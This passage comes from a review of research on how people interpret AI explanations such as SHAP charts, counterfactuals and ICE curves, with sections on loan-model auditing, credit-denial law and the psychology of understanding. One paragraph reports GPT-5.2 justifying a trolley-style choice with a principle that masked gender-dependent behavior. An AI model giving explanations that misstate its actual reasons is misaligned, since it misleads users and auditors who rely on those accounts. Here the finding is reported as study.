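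The success of the table of points is easier to explain, since its readers could look up the answers. The table described a logistic regression, while the other two explanations described a neural network. John-Mathews chose an application for which both models gave the same SHAP-style explanation, to make the groups more comparable. The result shows the value of a complete, simple model, but provides little evidence about whether a ranking or an average curve would have helped.

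### Predicting unexplained cases

People with technical training also have trouble with such tasks. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 using LIME and 22 using SHAP. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high in price. In a trial run, people had relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. Common sense could therefore help participants little, whereas it could have helped them in the loan studies.

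Each participant studied one explained prediction from each price class and then predicted the model's output for two homes shown without explanations. Participants got 35 of 92 answers right (38%) and answered "I do not know" 14 times. Guessing at random among the three classes would be right a third of the time. The results for LIME and SHAP did not differ significantly.

Both homes were difficult test cases because the model had misclassified them. Participants who worked out the correct price class would therefore mispredict the model's output, and many of the SHAP users did this. The low score may not apply to ordinary cases, but it does show that people learn little about where a model will go wrong from a few explanations of correct predictions.

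Jalali and colleagues then added explanations of counterfactual examples and of misclassified homes near the boundaries between classes. With these, the participants got 54 of 92 answers right (59%). Cases near a boundary probably help, since they show where the prediction changes. But some of the improvement may come from practice, because the questions were about the same two homes as before and nobody answered them a second time without the extra examples.

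The charts made it hard to compare cases. The scale changed from one SHAP plot to the next, so bars could be long even when all the contributions were small, and some participants took a long bar to mean a large effect. LIME described the same feature with different ranges in different homes, such as F1 below 0.26 in one and between 0.26 and 0.36 in another, although both homes were in the low-price class. Either difference could lead a careful reader to think the model's behavior had changed when only the presentation had.

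About three quarters of the participants said the first set of explanations didn't give them enough information to apply to a new home. So people who predict poorly aren't always overconfident. These participants had years of experience with models, and many could tell that three cases were too few. Still, confidence matched scores only among SHAP users, not among LIME users.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar gap in image recognition between what people noticed and what they could predict. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a neural network would recognize a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps, which are local explanations that highlight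 the pixels that mattered most for a classification. They saw these maps for the examples but never for the new photograph.

People predicted 60.7% of the results correctly with the maps and 55.1% without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Confidence was about the same in both groups, so the maps did not produce the false sense of understanding that Chromik and colleagues describe.

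The saliency maps had a much larger effect on what people believed about the network. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Visible parts or properties of the animal that a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or outline, made up 83.9% of the features listed by people with maps and 54.6% of those listed by people without them. People without maps more often listed general properties, such as the background or the lighting. A saliency map cannot highlight the contrast of a whole photograph, even if contrast affects the result, so people who rely on maps may come to think that such properties don't matter.

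People who know only that the legs mattered in several photographs also can't tell how much legs matter in general, or whether the network would still recognize a horse with its legs hidden. Participants often simply assumed that the network would be right. They predicted that it would be correct 67.3% of the time, but it was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs, which the researchers had chosen to include many errors. Across all groups, people predicted 79.4% of the network's successes but only 36.7% of the cases in which it missed an animal.

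### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Language models often state a general principle when they explain an answer, so readers may be tempted to apply it to other questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. When the volunteers could read its explanation of the original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a detail irrelevant to the follow-up answer. Hong and Roth take the results as evidence that explanations help, but confidence rose out of proportion to accuracy. How well an explanation predicts a model's other responses also depends on the task. In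 *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, by Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), human annotators checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's responses to similar inputs contained the content its explanations implied. They did 81% to 89% of the time for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

Larger studies use language models in place of human readers, so they measure how much information an explanation contains, not how people interpret it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, with five language models as predictors. The explanations reduced the predictors' error rate by 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one misleading explanation, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures to justify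 driving on and killing four men instead of swerving and killing four women. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The form of an explanation also affects how useful it is. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that naming the most important word in a text barely changed how well a language model predicted another model's answers, while quoting the most important sentence improved its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points.

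### What a few charts can show about gender

A reader who saw only the first of those two answers could easily have concluded that gender played no part in GPT-5.2's decisions. An auditor can make the same mistake with feature attributions. Suppose a bank shows an auditor the SHAP charts of a few applicants, and the bar for gender is tiny in all of them. The charts don't establish that the model ignores gender, though the auditor might naturally report that it does.

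For example, suppose that a bank scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score}=80-30\,w\,b$$

where *w* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *b* is 1 for a business loan and 0 for a home loan. Half the applicants are women, and 8% of each gender want a business loan. The model takes 30 points off the score of every woman who applies for a business loan and treats everyone else alike. The average score is 78.8.

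Among applicants for home loans, the SHAP value for gender is −0.6 for women and +0.6 for men, so 92% of all applicants have a gender bar of about half a point. Chromik and colleagues' spreadsheet left out effects of less than one percentage point. A similar display on this 100-point scale would show no shading for gender for these applicants.

Even the chart of a woman refused a business loan would understate the problem. A man with the same application would score 30 points more, and for a man, asking for a business loan instead of a home loan makes no difference to the score. Yet the woman's SHAP value is −8.1 for gender and −20.7 for loan type, so a reader might conclude that the type of loan was the main reason for her low score.

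If the auditor picks ten applicants at random, there is a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) that none of them wants a business loan. The auditor would need 36 charts to have a 95% chance of including at least one who does, or 299 if gender mattered for only 1% of applicants. These figures assume that the selection is random and that the auditor would recognize the important chart. If the bank chooses the charts, the auditor has no such assurance without seeing all of them.

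A large random sample without any notable gender bars justifies the weaker conclusion that large attributions to gender are rare. It does not show that the model ignores gender, and a bank with a million applicants could still be treating thousands of women unfairly. The model may also disadvantage women without using gender itself, through correlated features such as occupation or working hours.

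None of the experiments above tested whether people conclude from a few unremarkable charts that a model is fair. The closest evidence comes from *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), in which 818 people saw local explanations of loan recommendations. Each participant saw seven scenarios: three with a man, three with a woman, and one with a man and a woman who were identical in every feature except sex. The original model recommended a loan for only one of the pair. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

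After each scenario, the researchers measured what they call bias perception with four yes-or-no questions: whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, used all the features it should, avoided unnecessary ones, and was fair. A participant could answer the first question by noticing that sex was one of the inputs, without comparing any two applicants. Some participants considered a fairer version of the model discriminatory merely because its inputs included sex and age. The researchers did not ask which group the model disadvantaged, or by how much.

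Within these limits, the results show that chart design affects how biased a model seems. For the same model and applicants, the average bias score was 15.0 with one type of SHAP chart and 10.5 with ICE-like curves. When Kaufman and colleagues replaced the model with the fairer version, perceived bias fell by about a third of a standard deviation, so people did respond to a real difference. But every participant saw the matched pair, which nearly revealed the answer, and an ordinary set of charts may not contain such a pair.

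An auditor who has the model can create such pairs by switching the gender on every application on file and running the model again. In the example, the score would change by 30 points for every business loan applicant and stay the same for everyone else. Because the test covers every application, finding no changes at all would establish that gender had no direct effect on any of them.

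## From model summaries to beliefs about single cases

Researchers have paid much less attention to inferences from a whole model to one person's result than to the reverse. The main experiment to include them is the 2024 study by Xuan and colleagues, which gives strong evidence that people read more into explanations than they contain. However, few of its questions required participants to make inferences between the whole model and a single result.

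### How the experiment worked

Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, a crowd-work platform. Nearly four in five had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and about 70% had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Participants read about a home health system that uses seven measurements, including age, glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether a person's risk of a chronic disease is high or low.

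The researchers trained two models on a public diabetes dataset. One was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. It used all seven measurements and was right 81% of the time. The other was a decision tree, which used only three of them and was right 77% of the time. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so participants' misunderstandings could not be due to inaccurate explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 101 participants to the logistic regression and 99 to the tree.

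Each participant saw four explanations in random order. The two global ones were a bar chart of feature importance and the model itself, shown either as a formula with its weights or as a tree diagram (the paper calls this "model architecture"). The two local ones were a decision surface and a one-sentence counterfactual. Each explanation came with a different disease, model name and patient, so that participants could not combine what they learned from several. Even the global explanations came with one patient's measurements and predicted risk.

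For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about explicated information, which the explanation states, so the right answer was "true" or "false". The other was about unspecified information, which the explanation leaves open though readers may infer it, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

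### What people got right and wrong

| Explanation | Right on explicated information | Right on unspecified information | Same, logistic regression | Same, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| Decision surface | 85% | 24% | 27% | 21% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| Model architecture | 50% | 27% | 33% | 21% |

The paper gives the first column and the 39% for counterfactuals. The other figures are approximate and follow from its regression coefficients.

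Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. On questions about unspecified information, participants did slightly better than that with counterfactuals and worse with everything else. With feature importance, four out of five gave a definite answer about a statement that could not be judged from the chart.

Understanding what an explanation states did little to keep participants from misreading what it leaves unspecified. Participants who did well on statements the explanation covered and those who did badly on them scored about the same on statements it left unspecified.

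Xuan and colleagues call comprehension a double-edged sword, because the explanations people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. Participants also found these explanations easier, rating feature importance 1.8 points and the decision surface 2.3 points above model architecture on a seven-point scale.

This pattern comes from only four explanations, and their accompanying statements were not equally hard. For the decision surface, participants only had to find a point on a map and read off the prediction. For the counterfactual, they had to reason from a note saying it described the smallest change that would alter the result. If the smallest change involves both BMI and glucose, for instance, the same change in BMI alone can't be enough. This extra step may partly explain the lower score for counterfactuals.

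Confusion could also produce the pattern. A participant who can't follow an explanation might answer "cannot infer" to both statements, which is wrong for the explicated one but right for the unspecified one. A confusing explanation would then seem less misleading than a clear one, even though participants hadn't recognized its limits.

### Confidence, model type and education

Participants were more confident about statements that an explanation settled (72 out of 100 on average) than about those it left open (67). When the explanation was a feature importance ranking, however, this difference was not significant.

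On questions about explicated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly, for all four explanations. On questions about unspecified information, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer" when the explanation was feature importance or model architecture. The difference was not significant for the other two explanations. Xuan and colleagues interpret this higher confidence in wrong answers as overconfidence. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, since people who are unsure have a reason to choose "cannot infer" and will report low confidence when they do.

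Participants with the logistic regression recognized unspecified information more often than those with the decision tree (an average of about 30% versus 24%). The model made no significant difference to how often they recognized explicated information. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people over-interpret explanations more when the model looks simple.

But the two groups did not always judge the same statements. Where the unspecified statements were identical, the groups differed by about 6 percentage points for decision surfaces and by less than one point for counterfactuals. Where the statements were different, the groups differed by about 8 points for feature importance and 12 for model architecture. For feature importance, the logistic regression group judged a claim about BMI and insulin, while the tree group judged one about BMI and age. Many people believe that the risk of diabetes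 rises with age, so the tree group may have been more inclined to answer "true" whatever they thought of the model.

Participants with more education did slightly better on the four unspecified statements. Each step on a five-level scale, from no high school diploma to a graduate degree, was associated with 0.17 more correct answers. By that estimate, a person with a graduate degree would average about half a correct answer more than someone whose education ended with high school. Neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning had a significant effect on these answers, although only seven participants claimed more than "some" knowledge of machine learning.

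### Which inferences the statements tested

The appendix to the paper prints every statement. In shortened form, the unspecified ones were:

| Explanation | What it covers | Claim, logistic regression | Claim, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Whole model | Raising one's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk | Raising one's BMI and age will raise the predicted risk |
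| Decision surface | One patient | BMI and glucose influenced this patient's result most | The same |
| Counterfactual | One patient | BMI and glucose influenced this patient's result most | The same |
| Model architecture | Whole model | Raising a patient's blood pressure and BMI will lower their predicted risk | Blood pressure had the most impact on this patient's prediction |

People who accepted the claims about decision surfaces, counterfactuals or feature importance mainly made errors about content rather than scope, because those claims did not require them to draw conclusions about the whole model from one patient, or the reverse. The experiment did not test whether people take local explanations as global, because no statement was about whether a local explanation would hold for other patients.

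Participants may not have based their answers about feature importance on the chart. Most people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. This was also true of the logistic regression, where lowering a person's glucose and BMI lowers their predicted risk, according to another of the study's statements. A participant who answered "true" could therefore have been right about BMI without relying on the explanation.

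The claim about blood pressure in the decision tree is the only clear inference from a global explanation to the causes of one patient's result. Only about 21% of the tree group answered correctly. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume the feature in the tree's first question is the most important.

Yet this is an unusual case of global-to-local inference, because the participants had the patient's measurements and the whole tree, not just a ranking. They could follow the patient's path through every question that led to the prediction. Whether that is enough to identify the feature with "the most impact" depends on the definition of impact.

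The corresponding claim for the logistic regression is open for another reason. A higher BMI raises the risk in this model, so a higher blood pressure must lower it, because otherwise the answer would have been "false". The combined effect depends on how much each one rises. The explanation contained all the weights, but the statement didn't include the size of either increase.

One explicated statement did require a sound inference from the whole model to a single patient. The tree's importance chart showed that the model ignored insulin, and some participants had to judge whether insulin influenced the prediction for "this user" and for everyone else. The correct answer was "false". The experiment included no invalid inference from global to local based on a ranking.

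The participants already had the ranking and one patient's measurements, so the researchers could easily have asked them whether the top feature was the main reason for that patient's result. Without that direct test, the study clearly shows that people treat explanations as more complete than they are, but only partly shows that they carry conclusions between the whole model and single cases.

### Do people avoid "cannot infer"?

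The low scores could also have a simpler cause. People may dislike answering that they can't tell, even when they suspect it.

On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.875 of the eight questions. It was the right answer to four of them, and someone answering at random would have chosen it 2.67 times. Xuan and colleagues use this average to show that participants were not choosing the option out of laziness. That seems right, but the low average also fits with people being reluctant to choose it.

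Based on the regression coefficients, participants chose "cannot infer" for about 27% of the statements that the explanation left open and about 20% of those it settled. They rarely used the option in either case and were only slightly better than chance at telling when it applied.

Several features of the task may have discouraged participants from answering "cannot infer". Quiz questions normally have a definite answer. The study also admitted only workers with an acceptance rate of at least 95% on past submissions, and people who depend on such a record might worry that "cannot infer" looks like a lack of effort. Others may have chosen "false" to mean that the explanation did not support the claim, which is reasonable, but the study scored that answer as over-interpretation.

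Reluctance to choose "cannot infer" can't explain everything. The option was the same throughout, but when it was correct, people chose it about twice as often for counterfactuals as for feature importance, so the explanations or the statements must have made some difference. The least confident participants also chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times). Still, the scores probably overstate how many people would act on a false belief about a model. An experiment could reduce this problem by starting with a practice question whose right answer is "cannot infer", or by asking people to explain a result in their own words.

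### What developers take a ranking to mean

Professional model developers also rely on rankings of features by average attribution size. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools, in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. The interviews were about their work in general, but all ten said they used these rankings. They used them to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features were plausible, decide which features to examine closely, and tell other people what the model had learned.

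Several of them knew that these rankings have weaknesses. One called ranking features by importance "somewhat arbitrary", and some pointed out that an average can miss a rare feature that has a large effect when it is present.

Seven of the ten took part in a second study. Three examined a model that predicts the risk of death from health records, and four examined the income model based on census data. They started with the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP value and plots with a dot for every case. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and how they would start looking for faults in it. Most focused on the top three to five features in the ranking.

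Okeson and colleagues then also ranked features by range, by how often each made the top three, and by a "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the most extreme cases.

The developers began to doubt their first answers when they saw four rankings. One was "a little hesitant" and no longer knew which ranking to trust. Another said the comparison had widened the confidence intervals around each feature's importance. A third had at first listed capital gain among the influential features in the income model, but then saw that it ranked lower by how often it made the top three and concluded that a few extreme cases had pulled up the average.

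The dots in the first set of plots had already shown how much each feature's contribution varied from case to case, but most of the developers still built their account of the model around the ranking. Okeson and colleagues conclude that the variation was not prominent enough to prevent overconfidence.

Seeing more rankings did not always make people more cautious. One developer became surer that age was important because it was near the top of all of them. Two others described combining the four rankings into a list of features that always ranked highly. Such a list is a better guide to the model than one ranking, but it can't show why a particular person got their result.

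The study was small and had no comparison group. Everyone saw the single ranking first and the set of four afterwards, so some of the new doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice. The answers show how easily experienced people reduce a model to its top few features. But the developers never had to explain an individual prediction, so the study does not show how often people then apply those features to the wrong case. The developers also worried about time. One said that under the usual pressure of work in industry, it would be easy to skip the additional rankings.

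### Reasons for one person's decision

When a bank refuses an application, giving the applicant a wrong reason can be worse than giving none. In the loan model, the applicant who wants a long home loan and has recently missed a payment has a low score. If the bank relies on its global ranking and tells her that the loan's term was a main reason, she may apply again with a short term, which would lower her score from 40 to 0.

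The law often requires reasons for the individual decision. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for denying an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. America's Credit Unions tells its members in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

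A lender must give the principal reasons for denying a particular application, and the top features in a global ranking may not be among them. A lender might still think it safe to copy reasons from the ranking, because it lists factors that the model does consider.

The regulation is less strict about the direction of an effect. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful notice can therefore omit the direction of an effect, as a bar chart of feature importance does, and Xuan and colleagues' participants were quick to supply the missing direction themselves.

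The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this to AI, saying that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, which help people improve their credit or correct a mistake in their file. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that did not repeal the duty, because the circular only interpreted the regulation.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law group NCLC, and *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, list the same three main changes. The new rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons for a denial.

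The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found that her credit standing was too low.

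The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, ties this duty to the use of that person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. A ranking of features across all customers doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't show how the firm used any one customer's data.

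A complete description of the model isn't enough either. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step counts as a concise and intelligible explanation. This fits Xuan and colleagues' finding that people who could see the whole model judged only half of the explicated statements correctly.

The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and would at least be about the right person. However, participants in the 2024 experiment did only slightly better with counterfactuals (53%) than with the whole model, and about six in ten drew a conclusion about importance that the counterfactual did not support. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give the information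 to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling binds other EU courts that face the same question.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. They mention the Article 86 right but focus on the GDPR because the AI Act was still a draft when they designed their study. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

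The nine experts acted as a bank's internal legal consultant. A random forest had rejected a customer's credit application, and they assessed the explanations that the bank would send. Each expert saw a global SHAP plot and two of three local explanations: a SHAP plot for the customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other the conditions for approval. They did this twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

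The experts generally found the global plot insufficient because it lacked information about the customer's own case, such as which factors applied and how much they affected the result. One expert couldn't see how to use the plot to argue that a particular person was creditworthy. Another suspected it would mislead customers into thinking they could improve their chances by moving money from a savings account to a checking account.

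These lawyers recognized a limit that most of Xuan and colleagues' participants might have missed, but the lawyers' task made it easier to see. The questionnaire asked them directly whether the explanation gave the customer enough information to understand and contest the decision. They also saw the global plot without the customer's data, while every local explanation came with that data. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the importance chart appeared with one patient's measurements and result, which may have made it look like an explanation of that result.

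The experts preferred local explanations to the global one, but did not think these were enough either. They were evenly split on whether a local SHAP plot would allow a customer to contest the refusal, and a small majority thought counterfactuals would. Most thought neither was adequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. In the interviews, some experts asked for a justification of the decision as well as a description of how the model reached it. A SHAP plot may show that a customer's age lowered her score, but not whether the bank was allowed to consider her age.

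With nine participants, the study can't establish what lawyers in general think, and a court might judge the same explanations differently. The experts gave similar answers for the customer the model got wrong and the one it got right. An explanation matters most to the first customer if it helps her find the mistake, and the experts' answers give little reason to think any of the four explanations would have helped her do that.

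## How readers fill in what an explanation leaves out

Multiple-choice answers show that people draw conclusions that go beyond an explanation, but not how they reach them. Xuan and colleagues therefore interviewed nine people for their 2026 study and asked them to give a reason for every answer. All nine had applied for a credit card, and each interview took 70 to 90 minutes.

The model was a small neural network trained on home equity loan data. The researchers presented it as a system for deciding who gets a higher credit card limit. It used six features and was right 73% of the time. It gave a customer called Alex a score of 31. Participants looked at Alex's SHAP values, a counterfactual and his ICE curves, one at a time, for two minutes each. After each explanation, they answered the same four questions using only that explanation.

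None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. The SHAP values showed which features had the biggest impact and whether each had helped or hurt him. The counterfactual showed only what he could change to reach a score of 50. The researchers judged that the ICE curves showed this too, as well as which way the score would move if a feature increased. Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely said so and instead based their answer on an assumption.

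| Explanation | What it could not settle | Assumption participants used | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Which way the score would move | The sign and size of a contribution show what changing the feature would do | 4 |
| SHAP values | What to change | The signs show which way to change each feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features had the biggest impact | Features in the smallest set of changes matter most | 7 |
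| Counterfactual | Whether a feature helped or hurt | The direction of the change shows how the current value affected the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Which way the score would move | The effect continues in the same direction beyond the suggested change | 1 |
| ICE curves | Which features had the biggest impact | The size or shape of a curve shows the feature's importance | 9 |
| ICE curves | Whether a feature helped or hurt | The position on the curve shows the feature's contribution | 6 |
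| ICE curves | How the model treats other applicants | One applicant's trends and slopes hold for others | 9 |

The assumptions readers make are sensible guesses, which makes them hard to notice. One participant thought Alex's on-time payment rate mattered most because it "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". A steep curve shows that his score would change a lot if his payment rate changed, but if that rate is close to average, it may explain little of the gap between his score and the average.

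The loan model from earlier shows the problem with ranking features by a counterfactual. An applicant with a short home loan and a clean record scores 60, and would score 100 after changing either the term or the purpose. A counterfactual that mentions only the term makes it look more important than the purpose, although both have a SHAP value of −10. Another participant reasoned that a feature that has to increase "must have contributed negatively to the result before". That isn't always true, since an above-average income can raise a score and still be the easiest feature to increase further.

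Most rows of the table describe content errors, and only the last describes a local-to-global over-interpretation. When participants predicted a second customer's score, all nine assumed that the model responded to each feature in the same way for everyone. This would be true of an additive model, but nothing they had seen showed whether the model was additive. They also had to name a score with only Alex's curves to go on, so without a confidence rating it is hard to tell whether they believed the assumption or were guessing.

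The researchers may have missed one over-interpretation. They assumed that Alex's ICE curves could answer the question of what he could change, and all nine participants answered it by adding up the effects of changing several features. But each ICE curve holds the other features fixed, so the effects can only be added if the features don't interact. For the applicant with the short home loan, one curve shows that changing the term gains 40 points, and another shows that changing the purpose gains 40. Changing both gains nothing, because a long car loan scores 60, the same as the short home loan.

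### Adding explanations without correcting the first reading

In the second stage, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard and answered the four questions again. The dashboard contained every answer, so if their earlier mistakes came only from missing information, they should now have answered correctly.

Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for several questions. They treated the other explanations as confirmation when they seemed to agree and ignored them when they didn't. One participant ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP values appeared to match, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank features. A test that scored only the answers might have missed this mistake, because the SHAP values supported the ranking. The participant would have used the same method on the next customer,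 whose curves and SHAP values might not agree.

Another participant thought that Alex's number of loans had helped him because it was "at the peak of the curve", and cited the counterfactual, which didn't suggest increasing it. Xuan and colleagues count this as a misreading, though the argument is better than most. If Alex is at the peak, any other number of loans would lower his score, so in one sense his current number does help. But a SHAP value also depends on how the feature affects predictions for people unlike Alex, so it could still be negative. Whether some of these answers are errors therefore depends on what the questioner means by "contributed", which lay participants had no way of knowing.

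A third participant couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart and relied on the ICE curves alone.

In the third stage, participants chose one explanation to examine further and asked a chatbot about the model. A language model interpreted each question and picked a suitable explanation method. Ordinary code then ran that method on the credit model, so the language model did not make up the numbers. Afterwards, participants said whether the explanation they had chosen could answer each of the four questions. The chatbot supplied other explanations but did not point out when the chosen one couldn't support an inference, or why.

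One participant who had chosen the SHAP values also saw the global feature importance, and found the difference between the two rankings "very confusing". The rankings didn't contradict each other, but the chatbot hadn't made clear that one was about Alex and the other about customers in general. Noticing the difference is still better than blending the two rankings, because a confused reader may ask another question, while the bank employee who copies reasons from a global ranking sees no need to.

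Others kept their first interpretation. One still treated the features in the counterfactual as the important ones after reading about SHAP values. Another wondered why ICE curves couldn't provide a ranking but preferred them anyway, because they also showed what would happen if something changed.

Xuan and colleagues report examples instead of counts for these two stages, so it is unclear how many of the nine participants changed their minds about anything. By then, they had also defended their first answers aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them reluctant to give those answers up.

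### Causes in the reader

Chromik and colleagues, whose participants rated their own understanding lower after a test, attribute this to the reader's illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil described this illusion in 2002, using everyday devices and systems. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes their method. Rozenblit and Keil taught participants a seven-point scale for rating how well they knew how something works, and participants used it to rate a large set of items. Participants then explained some of the items in detail and rated themselves again. They rated themselves twice more, once after a question that experts consider central to understanding the item and once after reading an expert's explanation. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote explanations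 for four of them.

Ratings dropped sharply along the way, and many people were shocked by how little they knew. They were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories, so the effect is not just general overconfidence.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons people overestimate how well they understand how things work, and each could apply to someone reading a SHAP chart. People confuse what they can see in an object with what they know about it, and a chart's contents stay in view. They mistake a general insight, such as that credit history matters, for knowledge of the details. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't check their own against it. And they rarely have to explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing to do it.

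Ylikoski adds that a feeling of understanding is useful because it signals when people can stop looking for information. This may be why some participants kept to one explanation even though the other two were on the same screen. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. Exact numbers beside each feature could encourage that mistake.

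Psychologists haven't settled what produces the illusion. The usual view is that trying to explain something reveals gaps in one's knowledge of it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this in three experiments with 831 people. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people also gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. Since failing to explain a zipper reveals nothing about their knowledge of snow, they may have become more modest in general. Chromik and colleagues' participants, whose ratings fell when they wrote down how the loan model worked, may also have become more modest in general rather than discovered a particular gap in their understanding of it.

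The high initial ratings may also be partly due to the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean how to operate a device or how its parts produce its behavior. People who answer the first, easier question aren't necessarily overconfident about the second.

Whatever its cause, the illusion is about how much people think they know. It can explain why a reader doesn't look for what is missing, but not why all nine participants took the shape of a curve as a sign of importance.

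Research on what happens when people try to explain things bears more directly on these over-interpretations. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own color, so people could memorize all ten. Each also had a feature related to a pattern in which one type suited cold climates and the other warm ones. Half the participants saw a set in which all ten vehicles fit the pattern, and the rest saw a set in which two did not. After learning each vehicle's type, some people had to explain why it might belong to that type, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or had gone through the set 15 times.

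When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Explaining made people better at remembering which features fitted the pattern but worse at remembering the individual colors. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm and may have helped a little.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Giving followed patterns in age and personality, again with or without exceptions. One group explained the behavior while studying, and the comparison group expected to explain it later. Explaining while studying increased errors only when there were exceptions, most clearly on the exceptions themselves. That difference remained in the fifth and last round, although participants had seen the right answer after every attempt.

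The instructions in both experiments were about one vehicle or one person, which should have drawn attention to the particular case. Williams and colleagues argue that people look for a broad pattern anyway, because they find an explanation satisfying when it shows the case to be an example of something general. An applicant who asks why the bank gave her a low score may also be looking for a rule, even if her chart covers only her own application.

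This tendency could also lead readers to make the opposite mistake, taking a global explanation as an account of a single case. At the end of the first experiment, participants sorted new items that combined the color of one type with a climate feature of the other. Those who had explained were more likely to follow the pattern over what they had learned about the individual vehicle. Similarly, a bank employee with a global ranking and an applicant's file may interpret the applicant's case by the ranking even when the file contains a missed payment.

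The comparison is limited because participants in these experiments produced explanations, whereas bank customers receive them. Participants also got constant feedback, while the applicant gets none, so she has even less reason to give up a bad rule. Ignoring exceptions isn't always a mistake, either. The misleading climate pattern was right for eight vehicles out of ten, and Williams and colleagues note that when observations are noisy, attending to every exception can make people miss a real pattern.

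### Causes in the explanation

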